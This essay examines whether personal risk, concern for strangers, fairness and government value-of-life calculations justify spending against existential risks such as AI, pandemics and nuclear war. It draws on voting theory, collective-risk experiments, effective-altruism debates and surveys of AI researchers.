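Gelman, Silver and Edlin put the average chance of deciding the 2008 US presidential election at about 1 in 60 million. If the better candidate was worth $100 to each of 300 million Americans, a vote was worth less than a thousandth of a cent to a selfish voter. To a voter who gave every other American a tenth of the weight she gave herself, it was worth $50. Edlin, Gelman and Kaplan linked their model to survey evidence that people choose candidates partly for the good of the country. They also noted that each vote is more likely to be decisive when fewer people vote, which has a stabilising effect on turnout. Similarly, each person's work on a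 danger may matter more when few others are working on it, if the first few people do the most useful things.

Parfit (1981) had used the same reasoning in *Correspondence*, a letter to a philosophy journal. Several philosophers had claimed that people who want to do the most good should ignore tiny chances, and therefore had no reason to vote. Parfit took an estimate that one vote had a 1 in 100 million chance of deciding a presidential election in a country of 200 million. The expected benefit of one vote to Americans as a whole is then twice the average benefit to one American, so voting is worthwhile if the average benefit is more than half the burden of voting.

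He added that a person might sensibly ignore a one-in-a-million risk of causing a single death, but most people would not call a nuclear engineer irrational for worrying about an equal risk of killing a million. The engineer's own risk is the same in both cases. Only the number of other people at risk differs, and their lives seem to make carelessness wrong.

Aaron Steelman disagrees with the conclusion about voting. In *The Paradox of Voting*, an essay published by the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond, he argues that a vote "almost certainly will not affect the well-being of others" and that there can be no duty to cast one. He is right about the probability, but a vote can still have a large expected benefit, just as a nuclear engineer's shortcut can have a large expected harm even though it will almost certainly harm nobody. His suggestion to spend the hour on volunteer work or visiting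 family, where the benefit is probably greater, is harder to dismiss. Someone who acts out of concern for others has to ask what else the same effort could do for them, and a large number of expected deaths averted doesn't answer that by itself.

### Can a contribution make no difference at all?

The argument from concern for others depends on multiplying a small effect by a large population. It fails if the effect of one more contribution is zero, and some philosophers think it is zero more often than people suppose.

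Parfit used an example to consider effects too small to notice. Many wounded men lie in a desert, and many donors each have a pint of water. If the donors carried their pints to the men separately, much of the water would evaporate. If they pour it all into a water-cart, none evaporates, but each donor's pint gives each man only a drop. Anyone who ignores benefits too small to notice must conclude that every pint in the cart is wasted, even though every man gets more to drink than he would if the donors acted separately. In the 1984 essay, Parfit argued that an act can also be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together cause harm.

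Kristin Shrader-Frechette (1987) agreed with Parfit that people should not ignore imperceptible effects on large numbers of people, but she found his main arguments highly questionable. One of them relies on the claim that a pain can become less bad by an amount too small for the sufferer to notice, which many people doubt. The case for work to prevent extinction doesn't depend on that dispute. Such work has a tiny chance of success, but if it succeeds, the effect on each person is the difference between living and dying. In his letter, Parfit treated tiny chances and imperceptible effects as different problems. He thought it was plausible, though mistaken, to say that an imperceptible benefit is no benefit, but he didn't think it was plausible to say that a very tiny chance is no chance.

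In *The Inefficacy Objection to Consequentialism* (2019), Mark Budolfson disputed the odds assumed in the usual defence of vegetarian shopping. The defence is roughly that if a shop orders chickens in batches of 100, one purchase has a 1 in 100 chance of triggering an order for 100 more, so each purchase adds one chicken on average. Budolfson replied that real supply chains contain waste and spare stock, and their managers respond to many signals other than one customer's purchase. The chance that one purchase changes production may therefore be much smaller than 1 in 100, and the expected effect much smaller than one chicken.

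In the worked example, another volunteer may add almost nothing if a petition already has two million signatures or a government has already decided to regulate a laboratory. Her expected effect could be a thousandth of the average. But a thousandth of 800 expected deaths is 0.8, which is still a strong reason for a few weeks' work, though a weaker one for a whole career. The improvement in her own safety would be worth a tenth of a cent. Budolfson's objection can therefore greatly weaken the altruistic case without eliminating it, as long as her chance of making a difference is not zero. Avram Hiller's *Individual Climate Risks at the Bounds of Rationality* argues that it is appropriate to ignore many small risks. Whether that holds for very small chances of preventing extinction is a dispute more about probability than about self-interest.

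Julia Nefsky argues that in some cases of collective harm no single act makes a difference, because there is no precise point at which one more contribution changes the outcome. The expected effect of each act is then also zero, so it can't give anyone a reason to act. But *How You Can Help, Without Making a Difference* (2017) argues that people still have a reason to act. An act can help to bring about an outcome without making a difference to it, as long as the outcome might fail to come about partly because too few people act in that way.

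Her account gives people a reason to contribute that doesn't depend on their own gain, but it probably suits gradual harms better than extinction. Thirst in a desert comes in degrees, with no sharp line between them, whereas either some people survive a catastrophe or nobody does. If 10,000 people's efforts together can change which of these happens, then adding them one at a time must change it at some point, or at least shift its probability, though nobody knows where that point is.

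### Games in which everyone can lose

In some situations, avoiding a disaster is in each person's own interest. Researchers have created such situations in the laboratory by giving a group a target and taking away its members' money if the group misses it.

*The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change* (Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues, 2008) reports on such a game, played by 30 groups of six students. Each player started with €40 and in each of ten rounds could put €0, €2 or €4 into their group's common fund. If the fund reached €120, everyone in the group kept whatever money they had left. If it fell short, they risked losing all of that money. The probability of loss was 90 percent in ten groups, 50 percent in another ten and 10 percent in the rest.

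A player who gave the fair share of €20 had €20 left to take home. The table compares this with the average outcome when no player gave anything.

| Chance of losing everything if the group fails | Kept after paying a fair share, if the group succeeds | Average kept if nobody pays | Groups that reached the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 percent | €20 | €4 | 5 of 10 |
| 50 percent | €20 | €20 | 1 of 10 |
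| 10 percent | €20 | €36 | 0 of 10 |

When the chance of disaster was 90 percent, cooperating was worth five times as much as doing nothing, yet half of the groups still failed. When the chance was 10 percent, paying was a bad deal for the whole group, so it made sense for players to give little. Most estimates of the chance of a global catastrophe in the next few decades are closer to 10 percent than to 90. The parallel is loose, because the players gave up half their money to avoid losing the rest, whereas preventing a real catastrophe might cost each person very little and save their lives. Still, the experiment suggests that cooperation depends heavily on people thinking disaster is likely.

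Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, asked what happens when nobody knows how much effort is enough. They put 400 students at the University of Magdeburg in Germany into 40 groups of ten. Each player could buy ten chips for a common pool at 10 cents each and ten more at €1 each, and every chip in the pool paid 5 cents to each member of the group. If the pool was too small, everyone in the group lost a further sum. The players could announce a non-binding target and pledge beforehand, and the researchers did not tell them that the game was about climate change.

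In the simplest version, the group needed 150 chips to avoid a loss of €15 each. A fair share was 15 chips, which cost €6. Someone who gave nothing while the others paid their share saved that €6 but lost €15.75, because the group missed the threshold and she also lost 5 cents for each of her missing chips. So a player who trusted the others to pay had a selfish reason to pay too. Eight of the ten groups avoided the disaster, and in each of the other two a single player had broken a pledge. In a second version, the loss could be anything from €10 to €20. All ten groups succeeded, so uncertainty about the size of the loss did not make them less successful.

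The result changed completely when the threshold was uncertain. A spinning wheel set it anywhere from 100 to 200 chips after everyone had paid. Within that range, each extra chip lowered the chance of disaster by one percentage point. That reduction was worth 15 cents to the player who bought the chip, and she also got the 5 cents that every chip paid her, but by then each chip cost her €1. An extra chip was therefore worth €2 to the whole group of ten but left its buyer 80 cents worse off.

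With an uncertain threshold, groups proposed a target of 166 chips on average and contributed 77. In a fourth version, where the size of the loss was also uncertain, groups contributed 80 on average. Disaster was certain for 16 of these 20 groups and at least 80 percent likely for the other four, and all 20 suffered the loss.

Barrett and Dannenberg later found that the amount of uncertainty matters. In *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, they predicted that groups would succeed below a certain level of uncertainty and fail above it, and their experiments strongly supported this. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* reports that people facing an uncertain threshold still cooperate more than people facing no threshold.

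Nobody knows how much work would be enough to prevent human extinction, so the uncertain games are the closer match. Even the certain game would give an individual little self-interested reason to act, because each player in it controlled a tenth of the outcome. One person among eight billion has no such power, but a large country might. *Collapse, social tipping dynamics, and framing climate change* explains that a large emitter such as China or the United States could benefit from cutting emissions if it were confident that enough others would do so, because its cuts would then prevent the catastrophe. Self-interest may therefore be a reasonable motive for governments even when it is a poor one for citizens.

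The players were also less selfish than the theory predicted. With an uncertain threshold, a purely selfish player should have bought no chips, since even the cheap ones cost 10 cents and returned only 5. About a third bought none, but slightly more bought exactly ten, which was all of their cheap chips and none of the expensive ones. Evidently, many people will make a small but not a large sacrifice for a group of strangers.

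What others do also affects how much people give. In *Are People Conditionally Cooperative?* (2001), Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr asked 44 students how much they would put into a common fund for each amount that the others might give. Half offered more as the others gave more, but most of these students still offered a little less than the others' average, which would explain why contributions tend to fall over repeated rounds. About 30 percent gave nothing whatever the others did. Timothy Irwin, in *Implications for climate-change policy of research on cooperation in social dilemmas*, a background paper for the World Bank, recommends ways to punish people who don't cooperate, and better public information about how many do. These measures work best where people can see what others contribute. That isn't possible across the whole world population, but professional communities and groups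 of countries can monitor their own members.

### Rules that bind everyone

People who would not contribute voluntarily may still want a law that makes everyone contribute. John Stuart Mill gave the example of a shorter working day. All workers might prefer nine hours to ten, but if most of them worked nine, each would gain by working the extra hour. A legal limit solves the problem by removing that option. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, voting on such a rule turns the dilemma into a simple coordination problem, because people now choose between providing the good for everyone and providing it for no one.

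Suppose a law would lower the chance of extinction by 0.1 percentage points and cost each taxpayer $1,000. At the earlier prices, that protection is worth $10,000 to a taxpayer, so she should want the law to pass for her own safety, even if she has no concern for strangers. Whether governments should spend money this way is a larger question.

Even if she wants a law, self-interest may give her little reason to work for it. If a referendum gives her a 1 in 60 million chance of casting the deciding vote, her expected selfish gain from voting is $9,000 ÷ 60 million, less than a fiftieth of a cent. According to the same encyclopedia entry, some people vote and others free ride on them. Citizens can still free ride on the effort of getting a law passed, even if the law would stop them from free riding on the protection it provides.

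Seat belt laws are a weaker precedent for laws about shared risks than they seem. A driver who didn't wear a belt was mainly neglecting her own interest, and the law gave her a more immediate reason to protect it. Someone who ignores a shared risk may have judged her own interest correctly, so a law about shared risks has to overcome free riding as well as inattention. It can do so only within the country that passes it, because countries can also free ride by leaving others to reduce the risk.

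Treaties can sometimes change that. Barrett and Dannenberg cite the Montreal Protocol, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer. It restricted trade with countries that stayed out, so joining was in each country's interest as long as enough others joined. The threat of losing trade led countries to join when fear of the shared danger alone might not have.

Fairness gives people another reason to do their part. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart argued that people who restrict their own freedom under common rules have a right to the same restraint from those who benefit. Robert Nozick objected that nobody has to pay for books that a stranger throws into her house along with a bill. John Rawls avoided this objection by limiting the duty to people who have accepted the benefit voluntarily, but a person can't accept or refuse the prevention of extinction. Other philosophers think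 people can owe a fair share even for benefits they can't avoid. If they are right, a citizen should pay towards a reasonable programme even though her payment hardly changes her risk. Her duty of fairness is weaker when few others are contributing, which is often the situation when someone first warns of a danger.

Concern for other people does not have that weakness, because it applies to the first volunteer as much as to the ten-thousandth. It is also the only motive here that grows with the number of people at risk. The young man who gave up on the selfish argument kept a version of this one. He thought his estimate still made the work worthwhile because the danger was real to most people alive today. His own risk of death gives him no good selfish reason to change career, but he can use it to estimate roughly what each of the others stands to lose.

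## Is concern for people now alive enough to justify public spending?

Concern for strangers can give one person a reason to work on a shared risk, but there is still the question of which strangers count. Campaigners against existential risk often argue from longtermism, under which even a small cut in the chance of extinction would have enormous expected value. In 2022 some writers in effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good, suggested leaving that argument out of the opening pitch because they thought the danger to people already alive was reason enough to act.

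Neel Nanda (2022), in *Simplify EA Pitches to “Holy Shit, X-Risk”*, reduced the case for working on existential risk to two claims: AI has at least a 1 percent chance of causing human extinction in his lifetime, and biological threats have at least a 0.1 percent chance. Nanda, who works on AI safety, put his own estimate for AI at 10 to 20 percent. He kept the case short because both claims already sound strange to newcomers, and each extra claim may lose more listeners. He is sceptical of total utilitarianism, which implies that creating more happy people makes the world better, and he cares more about people alive now than about people in the distant future. He thought this disagreement with many of his colleagues had almost no effect on what he should do.

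Nanda, who advocates the survival argument, also admitted that someone can accept it and still not feel moved to spend a career on unlikely disasters. He finds it easier to motivate himself with intellectual satisfaction and the company of people who respect the work.

Two months later, Scott Alexander made the personal appeal more bluntly in *“Long-Termism” vs. “Existential Risk”* (2022). He cited Ajeya Cotra's estimate of a 50 percent chance of transformative AI by 2052 and told readers under about 50 that badly designed AI might kill "you and everyone you know". Biosecurity and nuclear projects also aim to prevent disasters in the next 10 to 30 years. He saw no reason to begin by asking people whether they value their descendants in the year 30,000 as much as themselves.

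Alexander did think the two outlooks could disagree. In his example, one project would certainly lift a billion people out of poverty, while another has a 1 percent chance of preventing a war that would kill all ten billion people alive. If poverty is a tenth as bad as death, both projects do as much good as saving 100 million lives, so someone who counts only the present generation should be indifferent. A longtermist should prefer the project that might prevent the war. But Alexander had to invent a guaranteed cure for poverty to produce the tie, and he expected such cases to be rare in practice.

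The philosopher William MacAskill, whose book *What We Owe the Future* would soon make the case for longtermism, replied in a comment below Alexander's essay. He preferred to promote the actual goal rather than a means to it, because people persuaded only of the means may not end up serving the goal. People who cut back on meat for their health, for example, may eat less beef and more chicken, which is worse for animals. Someone who joins the cause only to survive might leave if AI progress slowed, or might decide that the personal benefits of AI were worth the risk. MacAskill also cited message tests in which appeals to risk and to future generations both did well. One of the best messages, which could count as either kind of appeal, warned of the odds that "your children or grandchildren" would face a catastrophe.

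### What a donor gets for the money

Nanda did not compare work on these risks numerically with other ways to save lives, and Alexander did so only briefly. Alexander wrote that a one-in-a-million chance of preventing extinction is worth 7,000 lives, which would cost $30 million to save through the kind of charity GiveWell recommends. He thought that $30 million spent on extinction risk could probably achieve much more. Eli Lifland (2022), in *Prioritizing x-risks may require caring about future people*, found this far from obvious and attempted a fuller comparison, estimating the cost of saving one life while counting only people now alive.

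For AI, he assumed that spending $100 million a year for 30 years would reduce a 10 percent risk by 0.1 percentage points. With eight billion people at risk, that would save an expected eight million lives, at $375 each. The other estimates use similar arithmetic.

| Use of the money | Main assumption | Cost per life saved |
|---|---|---|
| Existential risk in general | $100 million to $1 billion removes 0.01 percentage points | $125 to $1,250 |
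| AI | $3 billion removes a hundredth of a 10 percent risk | $375 |
| Animal welfare | Ten times as effective as global health | $450 (equivalent) |
| Biological threats | About $2.4 billion removes a hundredth of a 3 percent risk | $1,000 |
| Nuclear war | $25 billion removes a hundredth of a 40 percent risk of a war that kills five billion | $1,250 |
| Global health | GiveWell's estimate | $4,500 |

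On these figures, saving a life through work on AI costs one-twelfth as much as saving one with malaria bed nets. Lifland nevertheless called the options roughly equal, because many of the estimates could be wrong by a factor of 10 or 100. He had found it suspicious that people recommended the same work whether or not they counted future generations, and he concluded that strongly preferring work on existential risk may require some concern for future people.

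The table's estimates are rougher than they look. For biological risk, Lifland started with a paper that implied a cost of $104,000 per life. He cut this about a hundredfold because the paper described its estimate as conservative and because the same work would prevent smaller pandemics. He meant to treat nuclear war as equally responsive to money but cut its cost only tenfold. With the same adjustment, preventing nuclear war would cost about $120 per life and become the best option in the table. This supports his point that people who count only those now alive may prefer to work on disasters that kill billions but leave survivors.

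Readers found other problems, most of which strengthened his conclusion. One noticed that the range in the first row came from a proposal about how much donors should be *willing* to pay, which doesn't show that any project can deliver at that price. Others thought AI risk was much harder to reduce than Lifland had assumed, or that the first billion dollars would do far more good than later billions. To match GiveWell's $4,500 per life, a donor would have to lower the chance of extinction by one percentage point for every $360 billion spent.

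Another reader pointed out that people now alive will gradually die of other causes, so a catastrophe late in the century would kill few of them, and those still alive would be old, with fewer years to lose. *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction*, an earlier estimate for the present generation, notes that the benefit to people now alive shrinks further if the risk is lower now and higher later.

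Alexander replied that ordinary people do not choose causes this way, and would not calculate if asked whether to save everyone they love or give chickens bigger cages. He added that his own view rested on a feeling that extinction "would be extra bad, even compared to many billions of deaths". Lifland answered that the original essay had left out this reason, and that recruiters should state it if it was a large part of why they cared. Lifland's criticism is fair when the aim is to persuade someone to change career. It has less force against a claim that governments should do more, which some of his supporters also accepted.

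### What a government would pay

A donor who wants to do the most good can send money to any country, but a government usually asks whether a measure is worth more to its own citizens than it costs. For measures that save lives, the answer depends on the value of a statistical life.

Suppose that each of 10,000 people would pay $1,000 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying this year. Together they would pay $10 million to prevent one death on average. The value of a statistical life is therefore $10 million, though this doesn't mean that anyone would agree to die for that amount.

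Economists obtain such figures by asking people what they would pay or by observing what they do, such as how much extra employers pay for dangerous work or how much people spend on smoke alarms and bicycle helmets. US agencies rely mostly on wages, while European agencies rely more on surveys. In 2021 the US Department of Transportation used a figure of $11.8 million, with a range from about $7 million to $16.5 million.

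To turn individual willingness to pay into a public budget, one adds it up over the population. If a programme lowers everyone's risk of death by 0.1 percentage points, and the United States has 330 million people, the value to Americans is

*$10 million × 0.001 × 330 million = $3.3 trillion*

or $10,000 each, as in the earlier example of a law that binds every taxpayer. In expectation, the programme saves 330,000 Americans.

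*How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, by Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley, makes a more cautious version of this calculation. It defines a global catastrophe as one that kills at least five billion people. The paper uses Toby Ord's estimates for the next century (10 percent for AI, 3 percent for engineered pandemics and 5 percent for nuclear war) to derive a combined risk of at least 17 percent, or 1.85 percent a decade if spread evenly. Such a catastrophe would kill at least five-ninths of the world's population, so an average American's risk of dying in one within ten years is about 1 percent.

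They describe this as about ten times the risk of dying in a car accident, though the 41,000 road deaths a year they cite make it closer to eight. Like Leigh, they treat Ord's existential catastrophes from AI as events that kill billions. But the case for spending depends much less on the total risk than on how much a programme would reduce it.

Shulman and Thornley propose a ten-year programme costing less than $400 billion. It includes prototype vaccines, better protective equipment, safer laboratories, arms control, research on AI safety, and a network that monitors waterways and wastewater for new pathogens. They expect it to lower the risk of catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points over the decade. The table shows how the value of that risk reduction falls under more cautious assumptions, and how large a reduction would be worth $400 billion. The final column and the first row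 are new calculations.

| Assumptions | Value to Americans of a 0.1-point cut | Cut needed to repay $400 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone dies, $10 million per life | $3.3 trillion | 0.012 points |
| Five-ninths die, $7 million per life | $1.27 trillion | 0.031 points |
| The same, discounted at 7 percent a year for ten years | $646 billion | 0.062 points |
| The same, counting only Americans already alive | $517 billion | 0.077 points |

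For the discounted rows, Shulman and Thornley assume that taxpayers pay everything at the start and get no protection until the end, which makes the programme look worse than it would be. In the last row, they use projections of age and life expectancy to remove the 20 percent of life-years that would go to people not yet born. The programme is still worth more than it costs. With the government's central value per life, a 3 percent discount rate and a cut of 0.5 points, which they consider more realistic, the benefits are over 20 times the cost.

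The programme could still be a poor choice for Lifland's donor. If its $400 billion lowers the risk by 0.1 percentage points, and a catastrophe would kill five billion people, it saves an expected five million lives worldwide at $80,000 each. A bed-net charity saves a life for about a twentieth of that. The same programme costs roughly $2.2 million per American life saved, far below the $7 million that even a cautious US agency would pay. Lifland and Shulman can both be right, because Lifland is asking how to help anyone in the world most cheaply and Shulman is asking how a government should protect its citizens.

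### Jones on AI

The Stanford economist Charles Jones reached even larger sums for AI alone in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (2025). He began with a 1 percent risk of death. If a life is valued at $10 million, an American should be willing to pay $100,000 to remove that risk, more than the country's annual GDP per person of about $85,000. If the danger arrives once in the next 20 years, that could justify spending about 5 percent of GDP a year, depending on how well the spending works.

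Jones compares this with Covid-19, when the United States gave up nearly 4 percent of GDP in response to a mortality risk of around 0.3 percent. He concedes there is little reason to think 4 percent was the right amount. The comparison also mixes private and shared protection, because people who stayed at home were partly protecting themselves from infection.

His model adds the effect of spending. In the main case, humanity faces a 1 percent chance of extinction over the next decade. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending an entire year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. The March 2025 draft gives an ideal budget of 15.8 percent of GDP every year for ten years, or 8.3 percent if the initial risk is half as large. Across a wide range of inputs, the average ideal budget is above 8 percent, and most cases justify at least 1 percent without giving any weight to future generations.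 Spending is not worthwhile when the risk is low and money does little to reduce it. In an interview article that repeats the 1 percent minimum, Stanford GSB (2026) puts that share of GDP at more than $310 billion a year.

The main result is hard to reconcile with the model's inputs. Spending 15.8 percent of $85,000 each year for ten years would cost about $134,000 per person. On the model's assumptions, this would lower the risk of extinction from 1 percent to about 0.67 percent. At $10 million per life, that reduction is worth about $33,000. The draft seems to compare the benefit of ten years' spending with the cost of one year's. If so, the budgets it recommends are much too high. Under the main case's assumptions about effectiveness, even the first dollar would buy only about 40 cents' worth of safety, so the right budget would be zero.

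But those assumptions are guesses, and they are more pessimistic than Shulman and Thornley's. In Jones's main case, $400 billion would lower the risk by less than 0.005 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley expect the same money to lower it by at least 0.1 points, over 20 times as much, though through a programme that covers several dangers. The two papers use similar values for a life, so their main difference is in how much the money would reduce risk. When Shulman and Thornley wrote, the world was spending less than $100 million a year on catastrophic risks from AI, so the first projects might well do far more per dollar than a programme costing a whole year's GDP.

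### From private to public value

Economists estimate the value of a statistical life from people's decisions about small risks, often around 1 in 10,000 a year. Shulman and Thornley stay within that range, because cutting each American's risk by 0.055 percentage points over ten years is a reduction of about half of 1 in 10,000 each year. Jones's 1 percent risk is a hundred times larger than the usual 1 in 10,000. Someone who would pay $1,000 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 chance of death would not necessarily pay $100,000 to avoid a 1 in 100 chance, and may not have the money.

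The more people pay, the harder it also becomes to give up each further dollar. Jones allows for this by assuming that when people's consumption halves, an extra dollar becomes four times as valuable to them. In the $3.3 trillion example, spending the full value of the protection would cost a family of four $40,000. Many families would pay $400 for a hundredth of the protection but could not afford all of it. This objection applies much less to the $400 billion programme, which would cost about $120 per person a year.

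Income also explains why poorer countries usually have a lower value of a statistical life. Their citizens have less to spend on safety, so adding up willingness to pay across the world would give most weight to the rich. This makes the measure more suitable for deciding what one country should spend than for deciding whose lives matter. Every country can still benefit from cooperation. Shulman and Thornley give the example of a $1 trillion programme that would cut the risk by 0.1 percentage points. On their cautious assumptions, it would be too expensive for the United States alone but could be worthwhile for a group of countries that shared the cost.

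A worker who accepts a dangerous job usually expects his family to survive him. In a global catastrophe his children and friends would probably die too, along with the people who might have carried on his work, so he might pay more to prevent it than to prevent an accident that killed only him. Governments have precedents for valuing the prevention of some kinds of death more highly. The US Environmental Protection Agency and the UK Treasury have each recommended a higher value for cancer deaths than for accidental ones, because cancer tends to be a worse way to die. On the other hand, extinction would leave nobody to grieve, unlike millions of separate deaths. For a catastrophe with survivors, the calculation also omits the misery of living through famine and collapse.

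However, it would be a mistake to add a large sum for people's concern about each other. A taxpayer who values her neighbour's safety presumably also minds the tax her neighbour pays for it. Shulman and Thornley accept the standard argument that these two concerns cancel out. That argument doesn't apply to concern for future generations, who get the benefit without paying the tax.

All of this assumes that governments can buy the reduction in risk. Shulman and Thornley defend their figure of 0.1 percentage points with a thought experiment about a huge number of worlds that fit everything we know about our own. They claim that the programme would prevent a catastrophe within the decade in at least one in a thousand of these worlds. They call this a low bar, and the programme would need to remove only about a twentieth of the risk they estimate. But they acknowledge that a full defence would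 need more detail, and that experts disagree about the effects of their nuclear proposals.

Measures can also make each other less useful. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that an engineered pathogen starts to spread and a 10 percent chance that it then causes an existential catastrophe, for a combined risk of 1 percent. Safer research might halve the first chance, and early detection might halve the second. Either measure alone would reduce the combined risk by half a percentage point. Once one is in place, the other would reduce it by only a quarter of a point, so a government that added up their separate effects would overestimate the total reduction.

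The case for the programme's pandemic measures is firmer because it doesn't depend on forecasts of unprecedented events. Covid-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, and pandemics that severe have occurred about once a century. Lowering the annual chance of one from 1 percent to 0.8 percent would therefore be worth $32 billion a year. Shulman and Thornley's pandemic measures would cost about $30 billion a year, over nine-tenths of the programme's itemised budget, while AI safety and governance would get at most $10 billion over the decade. A government could therefore justify most of the spending without mentioning extinction.

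### What the present generation leaves out

Derek Parfit compared three outcomes: no catastrophe, one that kills 99 percent of people, and one that kills everyone. If only people now alive count, the second is nearly as bad as the third, because the last 1 percent adds relatively few deaths. Parfit thought the difference between the second and third was much greater than the difference between the first and second, because survivors could rebuild, while extinction would prevent all later generations from existing. In *Is Existential Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost Effective?*, Alexandrie and Eden dispute part of what others have concluded from this, arguing that in standard population models preventing extinction is not uniquely cost-effective, even when future people count.

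Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) tested whether the public agrees with Parfit. According to Shulman and Thornley, only 23 percent of respondents initially judged extinction to be uniquely bad compared with near-extinction. The share rose to 50 percent when the researchers prompted people to consider the long-term consequences, and to 77 percent when they asked them to suppose that future life would be much better than today's.

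Most people thus seem to start from a view close to the one behind the cost-benefit argument, that extinction is terrible mainly because of the deaths, so that argument is a sensible place to start with the public. But many people evidently care about the future once they think of it, and an appeal only to present survival may leave out something they would find persuasive. Survey respondents didn't have to pay anything, however, so their answers don't show how much anyone would pay for later generations.

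The choice of argument affects what governments would fund. Shulman and Thornley give the example of a refuge where a small group could survive and rebuild. It might prevent extinction, but it would save few of the people alive today, so it does badly in an ordinary cost-benefit test. Nuclear war, by contrast, should get a higher priority from a government that focuses on present lives than from a longtermist one. Ord puts the chance of a full-scale nuclear war this century at 5 percent, but the chance that it causes an existential catastrophe at only 0.1 percent.

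Shulman and Thornley don't want governments to adopt longtermism. They think a government that treated the loss of future generations as overwhelmingly important would have to demand extreme sacrifices from its citizens for tiny reductions in risk, and voters would remove it. They propose that longtermists persuade people to care about the future, and that governments then count what citizens are willing to pay for it. An average of $5 a year from each American would raise $1.65 billion a year, which they believe could build extensive refuges. They also argue that a policy based on concern for people now alive would remove nearly as much existential risk as a longtermist one, because it would already fund the best measures. That claim depends on further spending being much less effective, which is plausible, but they don't measure it.

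Leaving out future people also avoids an objection from the philosopher David Thorstad. In *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (2022), he challenged the claim that preventing extinction has astronomical value. In his simplest model, each century of human life has the same value and carries the same risk of extinction. If that risk is 20 percent, humanity's expected future is worth only four centuries, because a later disaster will probably end it. Halving this century's risk adds half a century's worth of value whether the risk is 20 percent or 2 percent a century, because when the risk is lower, the reduction is smaller but protects a longer future. High estimates of risk therefore don't make prevention more valuable unless the danger falls sharply later, which Thorstad doubts.

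The argument from present lives doesn't depend on astronomical numbers of future people. If extinction would kill the eight billion people now alive, halving a 20 percent risk of extinction would save 800 million of them in expectation, and halving a 2 percent risk would save 80 million.

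## Can an uncertain or very small probability support the comparison?

Every calculation so far has depended on an estimate of the chance of a catastrophe. The first premise of the personal-risk analogy is that people can estimate this chance well enough for the estimate to be useful, and many critics think they can't. Others object that some chances are too small to deserve attention even if estimated correctly. Better evidence might settle the dispute about uncertainty, but it wouldn't settle how small a chance people may ignore.

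### Counted deaths and judged chances

The young man who calculated his risk of dying from AI (3.7 percent over 30 years) put it on the same chart as his risk of dying from anything else (5.3 percent). A reader of his post called this misleading. The 5.3 percent comes from counting people who died, while the 3.7 percent is a forecast of something that has never happened.

The writer replied that life tables also rely on extrapolation. His 5.3 percent assumed that British death rates would stay the same until 2052, with no medical breakthrough, no nuclear war and no pandemic much worse than the last one. He agreed that the AI estimate was less certain, but thought the two differed only in degree. An uncertain estimate may be too high or too low, so he thought it reasonable to compare it with a more certain one as long as both measure the same thing.

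The economist Frank Knight similarly distinguished risk, which people can measure, from uncertainty, which they can't. In forum comments under the name Jhrosenberg, two forecasters called nuclear war a near-perfect example of Knight's uncertainty, but thought that breaking the question into parts makes it easier. Samotsvety did this for London in 2022. The method helps when there is better evidence about the parts than about the whole. It can also multiply mistakes, since doubling each of four parts makes the result 16 times as high.

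The critics then asked for error ranges. One suggested that a tenfold error in either direction would be a very modest allowance for something so speculative. The table shows how an error of that size would change the headline figure of 41 percent.

| The AI estimate is | Risk of death from AI in 30 years | AI's share of early deaths |
|---|---|---|
| ten times too high | 0.37 percent | 6.5 percent |
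| right | 3.7 percent | 41 percent |
| ten times too low | 37 percent | 87 percent |

The claim that AI is his most likely cause of an early death fails this test because it requires a risk above 1.3 percent. The weaker claim that AI is more dangerous than driving narrowly passes, since an American's risk of dying on the roads over 30 years is about 0.32 percent. An advocate who expects large errors should therefore make the weaker claim.

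The writer resisted putting error ranges on his probability estimates. An error range around a thermometer reading shows where the true temperature might lie, but a probability already expresses how unsure someone is, so it is not obvious what a range around it would describe. He allowed that it might describe the probabilities he could settle on after much more thought. Such a range helps him decide whether to investigate further, but if he has to decide today, he needs a single number, which is the average of those probabilities weighted by how plausible he finds each one.

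If he found all three rows equally plausible, his average risk from AI would be 13.7 percent, well above the original 3.7, because the high case adds far more than the low case takes away. If he weighted the low case at 70 percent, the middle at 25 percent and the high at 5 percent, the average would be about 3 percent. So a person can think that the danger is probably slight and still face a substantial risk on average. In the contest essay *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, Bates estimates the risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AI at about 1.6 percent, but he warns that averages mislead when the inputs are uncertain by several orders of magnitude, and prefers to say that the risk is more likely than not below 3 percent. That is a useful description of the evidence, but someone who may die in the unlucky case still has reason to take that case into account.

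### What surveys of researchers can show

The medians of 5 and 10 percent in Leigh's lecture came from a 2023 survey by the research group AI Impacts, which has now run it four times. The latest round took place in December 2024, but its results came out only in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, the group wrote to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published in leading AI venues. About 10 percent replied, and the analysis covered 1,580 people. On the general question about extinction or disempowerment, the median answer was 10 percent, up from 5 percent in 2023, and the mean was 18.3 percent. Across three versions of the question, 51 percent of respondents put the chance at 10 percent or more, and 26 percent put it at 25 percent or more.

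A low response rate matters if the people who reply differ from those who don't. AI Impacts defends the 2023 round's 15 percent response rate in its methods *FAQ*. The invitation did not mention risk, respondents received $50, and about 95 percent of those who answered any question finished the survey. The best evidence against a serious bias is that researchers who had thought little or not at all about the subject gave the same median as everyone else, 5 percent. So although worried researchers may well have been more willing to take part, they did not produce that median.

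This doesn't show what the other 85 percent think. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich said he read the 2023 questions and declined to answer because he thought many of them were written from the point of view of people who expect disaster. Another researcher, Tim van Erven, took part but regretted it because the survey didn't explain how AI would kill everyone. But missing answers could also have lowered the result, since people who took their first degree in Asia replied less often than average and gave higher estimates of the risk.

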